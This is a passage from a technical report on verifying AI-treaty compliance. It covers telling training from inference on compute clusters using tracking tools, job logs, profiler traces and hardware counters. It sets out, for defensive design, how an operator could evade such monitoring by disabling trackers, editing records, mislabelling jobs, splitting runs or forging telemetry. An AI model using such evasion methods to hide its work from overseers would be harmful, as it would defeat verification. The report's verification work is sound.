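Centres have begun to use this kind of tracking to study AI software. Papka, Vishwanath and Simini combined XALT's data with scheduler records from Polaris, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, to study how researchers there use Python for simulation, data analysis and machine learning. They presented the work, *Evaluating the Usage of Python Libraries on a Production Supercomputer*, at a supercomputing conference in 2025. Papka's poster on the study reports that the laboratory's default Python environment lacked some frequently used packages, a useful finding for the staff who maintain it. Counting imports is enough for that purpose, because the staff don't need to know whether a job trained a model or only ran one.

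Polaris also shows how much these tools rely on users' cooperation. According to ALCF's *XALT*, the user guide from Argonne's computing facility, XALT runs with the user's own permissions. Users can switch it off with one documented command, and the facility asks those who do to email an explanation. This is sensible for researchers, who may find that the tool interferes with their program and have no reason to conceal which libraries they use, but an engineer hiding a training run could switch it off just as easily.

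The administrators are a bigger problem for a verifier. At a public centre they are fairly neutral, because they have no stake in what a visiting scientist runs, but on an AI company's cluster they work for the operator whose claim is being checked. They would write the filters that decide which programs XALT ignores. These filters normally keep clutter out of the database, but they can also exclude a training run. Administrators can also edit XALT's records afterwards, as they can the scheduler's.

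A verifier could reduce these risks without new technology. The two sides could agree on the filters in advance, and the operator could hand over a hash of the configuration and commit to the records every day. The verifier could then match tracking records to the scheduler's log by job number, much as Jones and colleagues did to calculate coverage, and ask the operator to explain every job that has no tracking record. These steps would not reveal work that bypassed both the tracker and the scheduler. The verifier would also need assurance that the machines run the agreed tracker, which requires attested software.

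Physical measurements can only partly check a program's name. On Blue Waters' GPU nodes, Jones and colleagues found that one application kept the GPUs more than 90% busy, while NAMD and two others averaged below 30%. Usage also varied considerably between jobs running the same application, so a measurement could rarely confirm which program was running.

### What the records reveal about users

Tracking data can reveal a lot about a machine's users. An XALT run record includes the user's name, project account and working directory, and NCSA also puts the user's name in each record's filename. Over months, such records show who works on what, with which tools and how intensively. For an AI developer, a list of imported packages might be fairly harmless, but function names could hint at an unpublished method.

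Centres remove or replace the most sensitive fields before publishing data. A public dataset from the Texas Advanced Computing Center, described in TACC's *Data Dictionary*, replaces project accounts and program paths with codes. Each account keeps the same code, which lets researchers follow a project over time but might also let someone with outside knowledge recognise it. Jakobsche and colleagues assigned random numbers to their volunteers, and the Blue Waters analysis grouped proprietary commercial programs under a single label, "INDUSTRY". A treaty verifier could not accept such a label without another way to check the programs it covers.

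Fuzzy hashes protect privacy only partly. Jakobsche and colleagues also argue for them on privacy grounds, since nobody has to hand over the program itself, but anyone who holds a copy of a similar program can compute its fuzzy hash and see how closely the two match. A rival could therefore find out whether a developer had built on a particular open-source project. Adding a secret random string, as with an ordinary commitment, does not solve the problem, because a string that scrambles the hash enough to prevent such tests also prevents the comparison that the verifier needs. It is safer to compare the hashes on a machine that both sides trust and release only whether each job matched a declared program.

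## What job records from AI clusters show

A verifier can get a job log from almost any cluster, even one with no software tracking. The log doesn't record whether a job trained a model, so the verifier has to infer this from the job's size, timing and outcome. Several companies and laboratories have published job logs (known as traces) from working AI clusters, or analyses of such logs. These give some idea of how reliable the inference can be.

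| Cluster | Period | AI chips | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | October–December 2017 | About 2,500 | Training of image, speech and similar models |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | March–August 2023 | 4,704 | Language-model development, without serving |
| RSC-1 and RSC-2 (Meta) | 11 months, published in 2024 | 24,000 | Research, including large training runs |
| SAKURAONE (SAKURA Internet, Japan) | December 2024–March 2025 | 800 | One medical language-model project |
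| ASI (Alibaba) | Six months of 2025 | 155,410 | Training, serving, batch inference and development |

The first two traces are now out of date. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied 96,260 Philly jobs from before the era of large language models. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, report that the average Philly job requested 1.9 chips, compared with 26.8 on one of Acme's two clusters. The older traces are still useful for showing how schedulers handle training, because that has changed less than the models have.

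### The fields of a job record

Acme's job log records each job's submission, start and end times, final status, working directory, and the chips, processors and memory it requested. Slurm operators can extract such a log with the sacct command, which *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) used to collect traces from four clusters. Kubernetes mainly holds the current state of each service, so an operator who wants a history has to store it separately. Alibaba's trace, from a customised Kubernetes, has separate records for each job, the tasks within it, and each running copy of a task.

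| Field | Usual pattern in training | Usual pattern in serving | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips requested | Up to thousands in one job | A few per copy, with many copies | Fine-tuning can be small, and one copy of a large model can span machines |
| Start times | All machines together | Each copy separately | A copy that spans machines also starts all at once |
| Duration | Hours to weeks | Until someone replaces or stops it | The ranges overlap |
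| Restarts | The whole job, after one fault | Only the affected copy | A short training run may have no faults |
| Number of copies | Fixed | Often follows traffic | An operator may keep serving capacity constant |
| Final status | Completed, failed or cancelled | Often cancelled or still running | Many successful training runs end in cancellation |
| Name or label | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | The user may choose wrongly or lie |

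Schedulers allocate all of a training job's chips at once because the chips exchange gradients at every step and none can proceed without the others. Philly's scheduler would collect chips for a job for two to three minutes. If it was still short of the full number, it released them and tried again later. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single failed task on Meta's clusters can force the scheduler to reallocate the whole job. When a job stops because a machine fails a health check, the system puts the job back in the queue under the same number. If a log shows 64 machines starting together, stopping when one breaks and starting together again, the job was probably training. But serving a very large model can also require several closely connected machines, which would start and stop as a group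 too.

A job's duration is a weaker clue to its purpose than one might expect. Only about 0.5% of Philly's jobs ran for more than a week. On Acme, fewer than 5% lasted more than a day, partly because hardware faults kept interrupting pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model). *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training and serving tasks on Alibaba's cluster ran for comparable times. Meta limits every job on its clusters to seven days, so a 60-day training run would need at least nine job records. A rule that applied only to jobs above a certain size would therefore have to add up the records from each run.

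A verifier who looks only at jobs whose final status is "completed" can miss most of a cluster's computation. On the SAKURAONE cluster, cancelled jobs used 73.5% of chip-hours. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) explain in *SAKURAONE* that engineers often deliberately set a training run's maximum length too high and stop the run once the model no longer improves. The cancelled jobs may therefore include those that produced the final model. Failed jobs were 16.9% of all jobs but used only 0.3% of chip-hours, because most failed early.

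Traffic patterns are a better guide to serving, but only when the record includes how busy the chips were. At Alibaba, users requested more chips by day than by night for both training and serving, so requests alone don't distinguish the two. On average, chip activity followed a daily cycle for serving but stayed steady for training, since a long training run continues through the night. Batch inference, which processes a prepared set of inputs without a user waiting, had a weekly cycle instead, with activity falling sharply at weekends.

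A job's priority helps identify batch inference but not training. About 99.6% of Alibaba's serving jobs and 94.1% of its training jobs had high priority, compared with 1.4% of its batch inference jobs.

### Few jobs, most of the chip-hours

Training usually makes up a small share of jobs but a large share of chip-hours. Acme's two language-model clusters, Kalos and Seren, are the clearest example.

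| Cluster and type of job | Share of jobs | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos, pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos, evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren, pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| SAKURAONE, 17 or more machines | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE, one machine | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| Meta, about 4,000 chips | Under 1% | 12% |

Evaluation means testing a model, usually by running it on a set of questions, so it is inference. Kalos's operator could truthfully have declared that more than nine in ten of its jobs were inference, even though nearly all its computing went into training. For this reason, an agreement should count chip-hours rather than jobs.

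This concentration also makes inspection more practical. Kalos ran about 20,000 jobs on AI chips in six months, of which roughly 640 were pretraining. A verifier could examine all of those and rely on sampling for most of the rest. Pretraining jobs on Acme often requested more than 100 chips, while evaluation jobs typically requested fewer than four, so the verifier could find most of the important records by sorting the log by the number of chips requested.

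Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a narrower task, is harder to identify. On SAKURAONE, continued pretraining (further training of an existing model on a large body of text) mostly used 17 to 32 machines, or 136 to 256 chips. The later fine-tuning phase used 3 to 16 machines. Konishi and colleagues associate that range with other work as well as fine-tuning, so a job's size alone would not identify it as fine-tuning. In Alibaba's trace, all kinds of fine-tuning are in the same category as other training.

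Neither the Acme trace nor the Alibaba trace allows the harder comparison, between pretraining and large-scale serving. Shanghai AI Laboratory serves its models on a separate cluster, which the Acme trace leaves out. Alibaba's trace includes serving, which made up 54.6% of the workload, but excludes the pretraining of the company's largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters. A verifier therefore cannot use the table's percentages to estimate how often a large serving deployment would look like pretraining. If companies do run the two on separate clusters, however, a claim that a cluster only serves models is easier to check, because a job that starts on hundreds of machines at once would be unusual there.

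None of these operators was trying to hide training from an inspector. An operator who wanted to could split a run into smaller jobs or make it look like serving, though this would probably slow the training. The patterns are therefore most useful for choosing which jobs to examine further, and an ordinary-looking log should not be enough to rule out hidden training.

### Who chooses the label

Some newer systems have a field for workload type, but the person submitting the job fills it in. NVIDIA's documentation for Run:ai, software that manages AI work on Kubernetes, describes three types: workspace (for experiments), training and inference. Inference gets the highest priority, and the system never interrupts it to make room for other work, but it may interrupt training that uses more than a project's quota of chips. The training type also covers data preparation, which doesn't necessarily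 change any model's weights. A label can therefore be wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. An engineer might even submit a training run as inference just to keep the system from interrupting it.

AMD's *Workloads*, the guide to a similar product called AI Workbench, lists inference and fine-tuning among its workload types. Jobs submitted another way, such as through Kubernetes' own command-line tool, appear as "Custom". A verifier would have to treat the type of a "Custom" job as unknown, and an agreement could require the operator to explain every large one.

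Researchers who study job logs also rely on names and labels. Hu and colleagues sorted Acme's jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used keyword rules to sort an academic cluster's jobs into serving, batch inference, training and others. Alibaba's users supplied its job types. These methods are reasonable when users have no motive to lie, but the resulting shares of jobs and chip-hours are only as accurate as the names and labels. No single label fits reinforcement-learning jobs well, because they may generate text and train on it in the same run.

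An administrator can falsify more of a job log than an ordinary user can. A user can give a job a false name or label, choose how many chips to request and cancel the job, but normally cannot change other users' entries or the start and end times that the scheduler records. If a rogue employee labels a training run as a chat service, the log still shows when it ran and on how many chips, so an honest operator could catch the employee by comparing the label with the pattern of use. Administrators can edit or delete any entry. When the operator itself is the suspect, the verifier has to assume that users and administrators are cooperating, so the log needs protection against later alteration.

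Labels can also change while a job runs. Alibaba lets users put a high-priority task on "Standby", often at night, by changing a label on its running copies. The system then pauses the service but keeps its container ready, and lends its chips to a low-priority job. Standby chip-hours reached about 10,000 at midnight. While a task is on Standby, two jobs have a claim on the same chip, so a verifier who adds up allocations could count it twice. The operator therefore has to keep the history of label changes as well as the final label.

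### How long the records last

AMD sets no fixed retention period for AI Workbench's logs. The system deletes older logs when disk space runs short, and AMD says they typically last one to two weeks. These logs hold the output of the programs themselves, which is better evidence of workload type than the scheduler's fields. A fine-tuning log, for example, includes the error at each stage of training and when the program saved checkpoints. An inspector who came once a year could find about 50 weeks of this evidence missing. The system might even delete the logs from the start of a month-long training run before the run finished.

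Two weeks of job records is enough for an engineer to investigate a recent crash, but the American safeguard plans for supercomputers required at least two years of records. Keeping job records for a similar period would cost little because they take up little space. Meta's two clusters ran about 4 million jobs in 11 months. At a kilobyte per job, the records would fill 4 gigabytes. Program output takes more space, so an agreement might require operators to keep it in full only for jobs above a certain size.

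Job records need to be linkable to one another as well as kept for longer. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Meiyi Li (2026) used Alibaba's public trace to estimate how much the cluster could cut its electricity use when the grid is short of power. Only 47% of the execution periods in one table matched a record of scheduling delay in another. The share rose abruptly around day 108 of 185, so Li discarded the data from before then for part of the analysis.

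Mismatched timestamps also cause problems. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) combined Slurm records with power readings from a cluster at MIT. The job times showed that the power data were five hours off until 14 March 2021, because one set of timestamps used local time. The error was easy to correct, but an inspector who missed it would have seen chips drawing power for jobs that had apparently not started. The readings also covered only chips that a job was using, so the analysis assumed 40 watts for each of the others, which are the chips a verifier looking for undeclared work would most need to measure.

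An agreement would therefore have to require at least the following from the operator:

- a record of every job whatever its final status, with a separate entry for each restart and the identity of the machines and chips it used
- a common identifier for all the jobs that belong to one training run
- a dated history of changes to labels, priority and the number of copies
- timestamps in a single time standard, on clocks that the verifier can check
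- retention for several years, with job numbers that match across all the records

For serving, the verifier would also want hourly totals of requests or tokens to compare with the number of model copies running. None of these records would cover work that someone started without the scheduler.

### What competitors could learn

Job names are the most obvious risk, since engineers often put a model's name, size or dataset in them. Even without names, the size and timing of jobs can reveal how a research programme is progressing. Konishi and colleagues' chart of daily job submissions shows large jobs from mid-January to early March 2025, with medium-sized jobs becoming more common from mid-February. Someone who knew nothing else about the project could have guessed that its main training phase was ending. A competitor with the same information about an AI company might be able to predict when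 its next model would appear.

Chip numbers and times also allow an estimate of how much computation went into a model. If *n* chips run for *t* seconds and each performs *r* useful operations per second, the total is

*C* = *n* × *t* × *r*.

The training job in the earlier example used 512 chips for 11 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a plausible rate for NVIDIA's H100, *C* is about 1.9 × 10²³. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the computation at six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If the competitor also learned that the model had 70 billion weights, it could estimate that the model was trained on roughly 460 billion tokens. A company might prefer to keep both figures secret.

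An agreement that limits training by the amount of computation would need the same estimate, so removing chip counts and times would make the log much less useful to the verifier. Job names, users and projects are easier to hide. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Lingjun Dataset 2023*, a two-week trace of training jobs, conceals the identities of users, customers and clusters but keeps the job names. For a treaty, it would make more sense to conceal the job names too. The operator could replace each one with a salted hash, as for other commitments, and reveal the original only for jobs the verifier selects.

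Codes that stay the same for each user still carry some information, as in the Texas dataset. *ATLAS*, a dataset based on an Alibaba trace, includes user tags among the inputs for predicting how long a job will run. Changing the codes every month would make a team harder to recognise, but the operator would still need a way to link the records of a single training run.

Alibaba obscured more details before it released the large 2025 trace. It reduced priorities to two levels, gave code names to chips from manufacturers other than NVIDIA and replaced calendar dates with day numbers. Li could still estimate the cluster's electricity demand for every hour. The trace contained no power readings, so Li used a model, which put average demand at 56 megawatts, with a range of about 46 to 69. Estimated demand rose by 39% from the first week to the last, which a competitor could use to gauge how fast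 Alibaba was expanding.

A verifier would need real dates and times, rather than day numbers, to compare the log with its own meters. It could receive them in confidence, or check them on a machine that both sides trust, while the public sees only totals.

The operator could also report small jobs as a single total. On SAKURAONE, jobs on four machines or fewer were 86.4% of all jobs but used only 4.6% of chip-hours, so leaving out their details would keep many day-to-day experiments private while the verifier still saw details for most of the computing. The agreement would have to limit that total in chip-hours as well as in percent, since 4.6% of a 100,000-chip cluster equals 4,600 chips running all the time, enough for a substantial training run.

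## Profiler traces of a training step and a serving request

A profiler trace lists every kernel that a chip ran, with its start time and duration, along with the data transfers. This is much more direct evidence than a job log, from which the verifier has to guess what the chips did based on how many ran and for how long. Engineers collect traces to find out why a program is slow, and they usually trace only a few training steps or requests at a time.

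Suppose the engineer with 512 chips traces one training step, and her colleague traces one request to the finished model. Each trace would contain thousands of kernels, in roughly this order:

| Order | Training step | Serving request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward pass over thousands of tokens | Prefill: a forward pass over the whole prompt, which fills the attention cache |
| 2 | Loss: a comparison of the model's predictions with the real next tokens | Sampling: the choice of the answer's first token |
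| 3 | Backward pass, from the last layer to the first | Decode: a forward pass for one new token, which reads the cache |
| 4 | Gradient exchange between chips, mostly during the backward pass | Sampling: the choice of the next token |
| 5 | Optimizer update of the weights | Decode and sampling again, until the answer ends |

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Each layer does this using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, from each earlier token. The serving program stores them in the attention cache so the chip doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore appears in the trace as about 500 short, nearly identical passes, with slightly longer cache reads each time. Ordinary training doesn't need the cache because the whole text is available from the start. Its trace shows one forward pass through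 the layers and one backward pass, which takes about twice as much work.

### The arithmetic of one layer

Most of a language model's computation happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of inputs *X* by a matrix of weights *W*:

*Y* = *XW*.

*X* has *m* rows, one for each token, and *a* columns. *W* has *a* rows and *b* columns, so *Y* has *m* rows and *b* columns. To compute one number in *Y*, the chip multiplies *a* pairs of numbers and adds up the results, which takes about 2*a* operations. *Y* contains *mb* numbers, so the whole multiplication takes 2*mab* operations. The layer has *ab* weights, so the forward pass takes two operations per weight per token.

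In the backward pass, the layer receives a matrix *G*, which describes how the loss would change with each number in *Y*. The chip has to compute two things from it:

- the weight gradient, *X*ᵀ*G*, which the optimizer uses to update *W*
- the input gradient, *GW*ᵀ, which the previous layer receives as its own *G*

(The ᵀ means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped.) The weight gradient has *ab* numbers that take 2*m* operations each, and the input gradient has *ma* numbers that take 2*b* each. Both come to 2*mab*, the same as the forward multiplication. With 8,192 tokens and a layer of 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each of the three multiplications takes about 275 billion operations, or about 0.7 milliseconds at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier for an H100.

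For a model with *N* weights, inference therefore takes about 2*N* operations per token. Training takes about 6*N*, with 2*N* in the forward pass and 4*N* in the backward pass. The rule of thumb for estimating a model's training tokens comes from this. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations for each token it processes or generates during inference, and 420 billion for each token it trains on.

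The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which take up a growing share of the work as texts get longer. It also leaves out the optimizer, which does perhaps a dozen operations per weight. These are negligible because they happen only once per step, and a step can cover millions of tokens. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, and *N* counts only those.

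Training can also take more than 6*N* operations per token. The chip needs *X* again to compute the weight gradient, but storing every layer's *X* until the backward pass may take more memory than the chip has. Many programs therefore discard some of these inputs, called activations, and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them means running the forward pass twice, which raises the total to 8*N*. Programs often recompute only the activations that take a lot of memory to store and little computation to recompute, which keeps the total close to 6*N*. In a trace, recomputation appears as forward kernels in the middle of the backward pass. A verifier who missed it and divided the total operations by 6*N* could overestimate the number of training tokens by a third.

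The factor of three between training and inference applies per token, so the verifier needs a token count as well as an operation count. If a cluster performed 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations with the 70-billion-weight model, it could have trained on one billion tokens or served three billion. If the request logs show only one billion served tokens, two-thirds of the computation is unexplained. Some of the excess may have a legitimate cause. For example, many services let a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, and the rejected drafts use computation without appearing in any answer.

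### Heavy arithmetic without training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that training takes three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. The ratio is only a rough guide, because decode spends much of its energy moving weights out of memory.

The number of operations the chip performs per byte moved depends on the number of rows in *X*. In the layer above, with two bytes per number, decoding a single token takes about one operation per byte. A batch of 8,192 tokens takes about 1,600 operations per byte, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to move a byte. Decoding for a few users therefore leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data, whereas training keeps them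 busy.

This ratio of operations to bytes, called arithmetic intensity, can't identify training on its own, because prefill is also a large forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 (35.3%) fell within the range for training. Language-model prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, and some image models reached the training range even when processing one image at a time. Decode stayed well below that range. Low intensity is therefore reasonable evidence of decode, but high intensity could mean either prefill or training. A verifier has to look at which kernels ran, and in what order, to tell those two apart.

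### Kernels that indicate training

| Kernel or pattern | Where it occurs | Value as evidence of training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update of the weights | Training | Very strong |
| Weight-gradient multiplication | Training | Strong |
| Backward pass of attention | Training, and some analysis of models | Fairly strong |
| Exchange of data between chips | Both | Depends on what the chips exchange |
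| Loss calculation | Training and some evaluation | Weak |
| Forward multiplication, attention, normalisation | Both | None |
| Sampling and cache reads | Text generation | None, but they don't rule out training at another time |

The weight gradient has a distinctive shape. A forward multiplication gives a result with one row per token. The weight gradient, *X*ᵀ*G*, sums contributions from all the tokens and has the same shape as the weight matrix. Ordinary inference does not use such a result. The input gradient is harder to recognise because it has one row per token and could be mistaken for another forward multiplication.

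An optimizer update is stronger evidence still, because it changes the weights. Researchers sometimes run a backward pass only to find out which words in a prompt influenced an answer, without changing the model. A verifier that follows Kimpson and counts only periods with a complete optimizer step as training would exclude such analysis. But the update is brief, and programs often add up gradients from several batches before applying them, so a short trace of training might contain forward and backward passes but no update. The trace should therefore cover at least one full step of any training the operator might be running.

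Some kinds of training are harder to detect in a trace. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The frozen layers still pass gradients back but need no weight gradients of their own, so the compute falls to about 4*N*. The remaining weight-gradient multiplications and the optimizer update are both small. Other methods avoid the backward pass by trying small random changes to the weights. They are usually far less efficient for training a large model from scratch, but because they exist, a trace without a backward pass doesn't quite rule out training.

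Serving a model too large for one chip requires communication between chips, as training does, so this communication needs closer inspection. In one common form of training, each chip holds only a share of the weights. An operation called all-gather collects a layer's weights before the chips use them, and another called reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and gives each chip its share of the total. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise this traffic in the training of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. A verifier with a trace could also check how much data the chips exchanged. In training, they exchange gradients, which take up about as much space as the weights, whereas in serving they mostly exchange intermediate results, whose size depends on the number of tokens.

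Sampling and cache reads show that a model was generating text, but reinforcement learning does that too, between its training steps.

### Why kernel names are unreliable

Many standard kernels have revealing names. The name of a kernel for the backward pass of attention often contains "bwd", and an optimizer kernel's name may contain "adam", after the most widely used optimizer. Matrix multiplications make up most of the work, but their names usually describe technical details such as the number format, not whether the result is a prediction or a gradient.

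Ordinary optimisation removes many of these clues. PyTorch's compiler merges small operations into new kernels and names them automatically. Engineers also fuse operations by hand so that the chip reads the data from memory once instead of several times. Serving programs often record the kernels of a decode pass and replay them as a unit, which some profilers show as a single entry.

Honest operators have good reasons to write custom kernels, which can have any name. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) examined vLLM, a popular serving program, on NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication processes matrices in blocks called tiles. In decode, the matrices have too few rows to fill a tile. The paper surveyed every tile the library can produce, found none that solved the problem, and concluded that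 the solution has to be a custom kernel. A verifier that treated unfamiliar kernel names as suspicious would therefore flag many well-run serving clusters.

Shapes, order and operation counts are more reliable than names, because they follow from the mathematics. A custom kernel could combine the weight gradient with the optimizer update, but it would still have to multiply inputs by gradients and add up the results over all the tokens. The verifier could also run the operator's declared program on a trusted machine and keep that trace for comparison. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes earlier security research on this approach, called golden model-based validation, which compares a kernel's behaviour with a reference from known-good runs. The reference would have to come from the same type of chip and the same library versions, because a different chip or version can change which kernels run.

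Nobody yet knows how well these checks would work against kernels written to mislead a verifier. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier against 20 families of evasion strategy, but they implemented all of them in PyTorch and name custom kernels as an untested risk.

### Wave and the cost of detailed counters

Hardware counters are circuits in the chip that count events such as arithmetic operations or bytes loaded from memory, so they can be used to describe a kernel without relying on its name. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check claims about the size of a model that someone else is running. The number of operations a layer's kernels perform and the number of bytes they load depend on the layer's width, so the readings limit which models could have produced them.

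sept-usc's *Wave*, the code and data that accompany the paper, tests two kinds of claim. The first is that a model has at least a certain size, which matters to a customer who pays a cloud provider for a large model and might be getting a small one. Wave searches for a smaller model that would also explain the readings, and the claim fails if it finds one. This test uses versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on an H100 and two consumer chips.

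The second claim, that a model is no larger than a certain size, is closer to what an AI agreement might need. In this test, the operator tries to hide a model's size by splitting its layers into several smaller multiplications. The published data cover one case without splitting, three with every layer split and ten with random splits. All 14 use layers 1,024 wide, much narrower than those in today's large models. In both tests, the claimed limit is 25% above or below the true size, so the results apply to discrepancies of about that size.

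According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave uses 24 counters to identify inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. That figure measures how well it distinguishes families of inference workload from each other, not training from inference. Even on that task, it would misclassify 700 to 1,300 of every 10,000 workloads, so its results are better suited to choosing what to inspect than to accusing anyone.

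The larger problem is speed. Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a program takes 13 to 54 times as long. A ten-second answer would take two to nine minutes, and the engineer's 11-day training run would take at least 143 days. Wave reads the counters with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for examining individual kernels. A chip can record only some of its counters at a time, so the tool typically runs each kernel repeatedly and restores the memory between runs. It also tends to run kernels one after another, which removes the normal overlap between computation and communication.

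No operator would accept this on a working cluster, but a verifier could use it for spot checks. If the operator hands over a declared training step or serving request to be replayed on a trusted machine, the verifier can collect the counters there, and even a 54-fold slowdown would not delay any customers.

### Lighter tracing

A profiler that records only the name and time of each kernel adds much less overhead, because each kernel runs only once. Operators have their own reasons to use such tools in production. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing system developed at Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University for online language-model services. These services have strict targets for response time, so even occasional slow responses matter. A rare delay is hard to reproduce, so it helps to have a tracer running when one happens. Training depends more on overall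 throughput, so its operator has less reason to trace every step.

*ProfInfer* uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs observe other software without changing it. The tool records each operation in a model's forward pass, along with some hardware counters. It is designed for phones and other small devices, and it attaches to the inference program llama.cpp. A data centre would need different probes for each training or serving program, and the operator would have to tell the verifier whenever it changed that program.

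The level of detail recorded can affect overhead more than the choice of tool. *WarpGuard* (2026) is a prototype that gathers evidence of the path a program took through its code, on both the main processor and the AI chip. On the md benchmark, recording every short block of instructions produced 2.5 billion records and an overhead of 9.3×. Recording only functions cut the overhead to 1.3×. A verifier who wants to tell training from inference rarely needs to know what happened inside a kernel, so the coarser record would usually be enough.

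Storage would not be a serious obstacle either. Suppose each of the engineer's 512 chips runs 5,000 kernels per step, a step takes ten seconds, and each kernel's trace entry takes 100 bytes. A trace of the whole 11-day run would fill about 24 terabytes. The operator could keep the full trace and give the verifier only a daily hash of it, then reveal the trace for whichever minutes the verifier selects.

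### Who runs the profiler

The operator's administrators decide whether a profiler runs, on which chips and when. NVIDIA's driver normally lets only administrators read the detailed counters. A PyTorch trace is an ordinary text file, so anyone who has it can edit it.

A convincing trace is harder to fake than a job log because its timings have to fit what the chip can do. If a trace showed the 275-billion-operation multiplication finishing in 0.1 milliseconds, the chip would have had to run at more than twice an H100's maximum 16-bit speed. But a dishonest operator could submit a genuine trace of some other work. The verifier should therefore choose which period to examine after the operator has committed to its traces. It could then compare the trace with a physical signal it has measured itself, such as the supply current that Kimpson measures.

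Rahman and Tajdari accept that anyone with enough control over the software can forge even simple readings of power and temperature. They call for sending the readings from the chip over a path the operator can't alter, signing them, and proving that the approved monitoring program is running. A profiler would need the same protections, and it collects far more data through more complicated software.

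The verifier is in a better position if it trusts the cloud provider and the suspect is a customer, because the provider usually controls the underlying system and can run a monitor there that the customer can't change. This doesn't work if the customer rents whole machines and installs the operating system.

Chip designers are another possible source of traces. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) proposes that they collect performance data from chips in everyday use to improve future designs. The two sides of an agreement could adapt such a system if both trusted the designer. Users would also need protection from the designer, and the paper finds that existing tools lack this.

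### What a trace reveals about a model

A competitor could reconstruct much of a model's architecture from one trace. Suppose the trace shows the same seven forward multiplications repeating 80 times. Two use weight matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, two of 8,192 by 1,024, and three of 8,192 by 28,672. These add up to 856 million weights per layer and 68 billion for all 80 layers. The two narrow matrices would also suggest that the developer chose a small attention cache to make serving cheaper.

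The communication kernels show how the developer divides a model among its chips, and the gaps between kernels show how well that layout works. The name of a custom kernel may hint at an unpublished technique, and its duration shows how much time the technique saves. The traces don't include the weights or the training data, so the competitor could not copy the model from them, but it could skip many expensive experiments.

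An operator can leave some of this out. PyTorch's profiler records the shapes of matrices only if the engineer asks for them. *ProfInfer* works from a data structure that contains each operation's type, name and dimensions, and an agreement could require the tool to discard the names and dimensions. But timings and counters also carry information about shapes, which is why Wave can use them to check a model's size. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment by Maia and colleagues (2022) that recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable.

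Serving traces may also reveal private information about users. In a mixture-of-experts model, which experts process a token depends partly on the token's meaning. *MoEcho* (2025) shows that an attacker who observes this routing indirectly can compromise users' privacy. A trace that records how many tokens went to each expert would contain similar information, so operators would have reason to withhold those counts even from a verifier they trusted to see the model's architecture.

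Analysing the full trace on a machine that both sides trust would be safer. For each selected period, the machine could report whether it found an optimizer update or a weight-gradient multiplication, and what share of chip time it could not classify. A large unclassified share would justify a closer look at the unclassified kernels on the same machine, without giving the verifier a copy.

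## Reinforcement learning: training and serving in one job

Reinforcement learning makes job logs and profiler traces harder to interpret because it trains a model and runs it in the same job. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, could be an answer to a maths problem or a long series of commands meant to repair a program.

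Developers use reinforcement learning mainly after pretraining, to improve a model's reasoning and coding. Some of these jobs are very large. According to *Laminar* (2025), xAI scaled one to 200,000 chips.

Generating rollouts is inference, and a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens for a single prompt. Training frameworks generate text slowly, so developers now run serving engines inside the training job, often the same ones companies use to serve customers. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) describes an early design that switched one model between an inference mode and a training mode. *Bidirectional Resource Scheduling for Disaggregated and Asynchronous RL Post-Training* (2026) names the serving engines vLLM and SGLang as typical software for generating rollouts, and PyTorch FSDP and Megatron-LM for training on the rollouts. A verifier who finds vLLM on a cluster therefore can't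 conclude that the cluster serves users.

### One cycle of the loop

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on maths and programming problems. Each cycle went roughly like this:

1. The serving engine, vLLM, wrote 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, which made 4,096 rollouts.
2. Reward code gave each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, with a deduction for missing a target length.
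3. The training engine, built on FSDP, updated the weights eight times, using 512 rollouts each time.
4. The new weights went back to the serving engine, which used them for a later batch.

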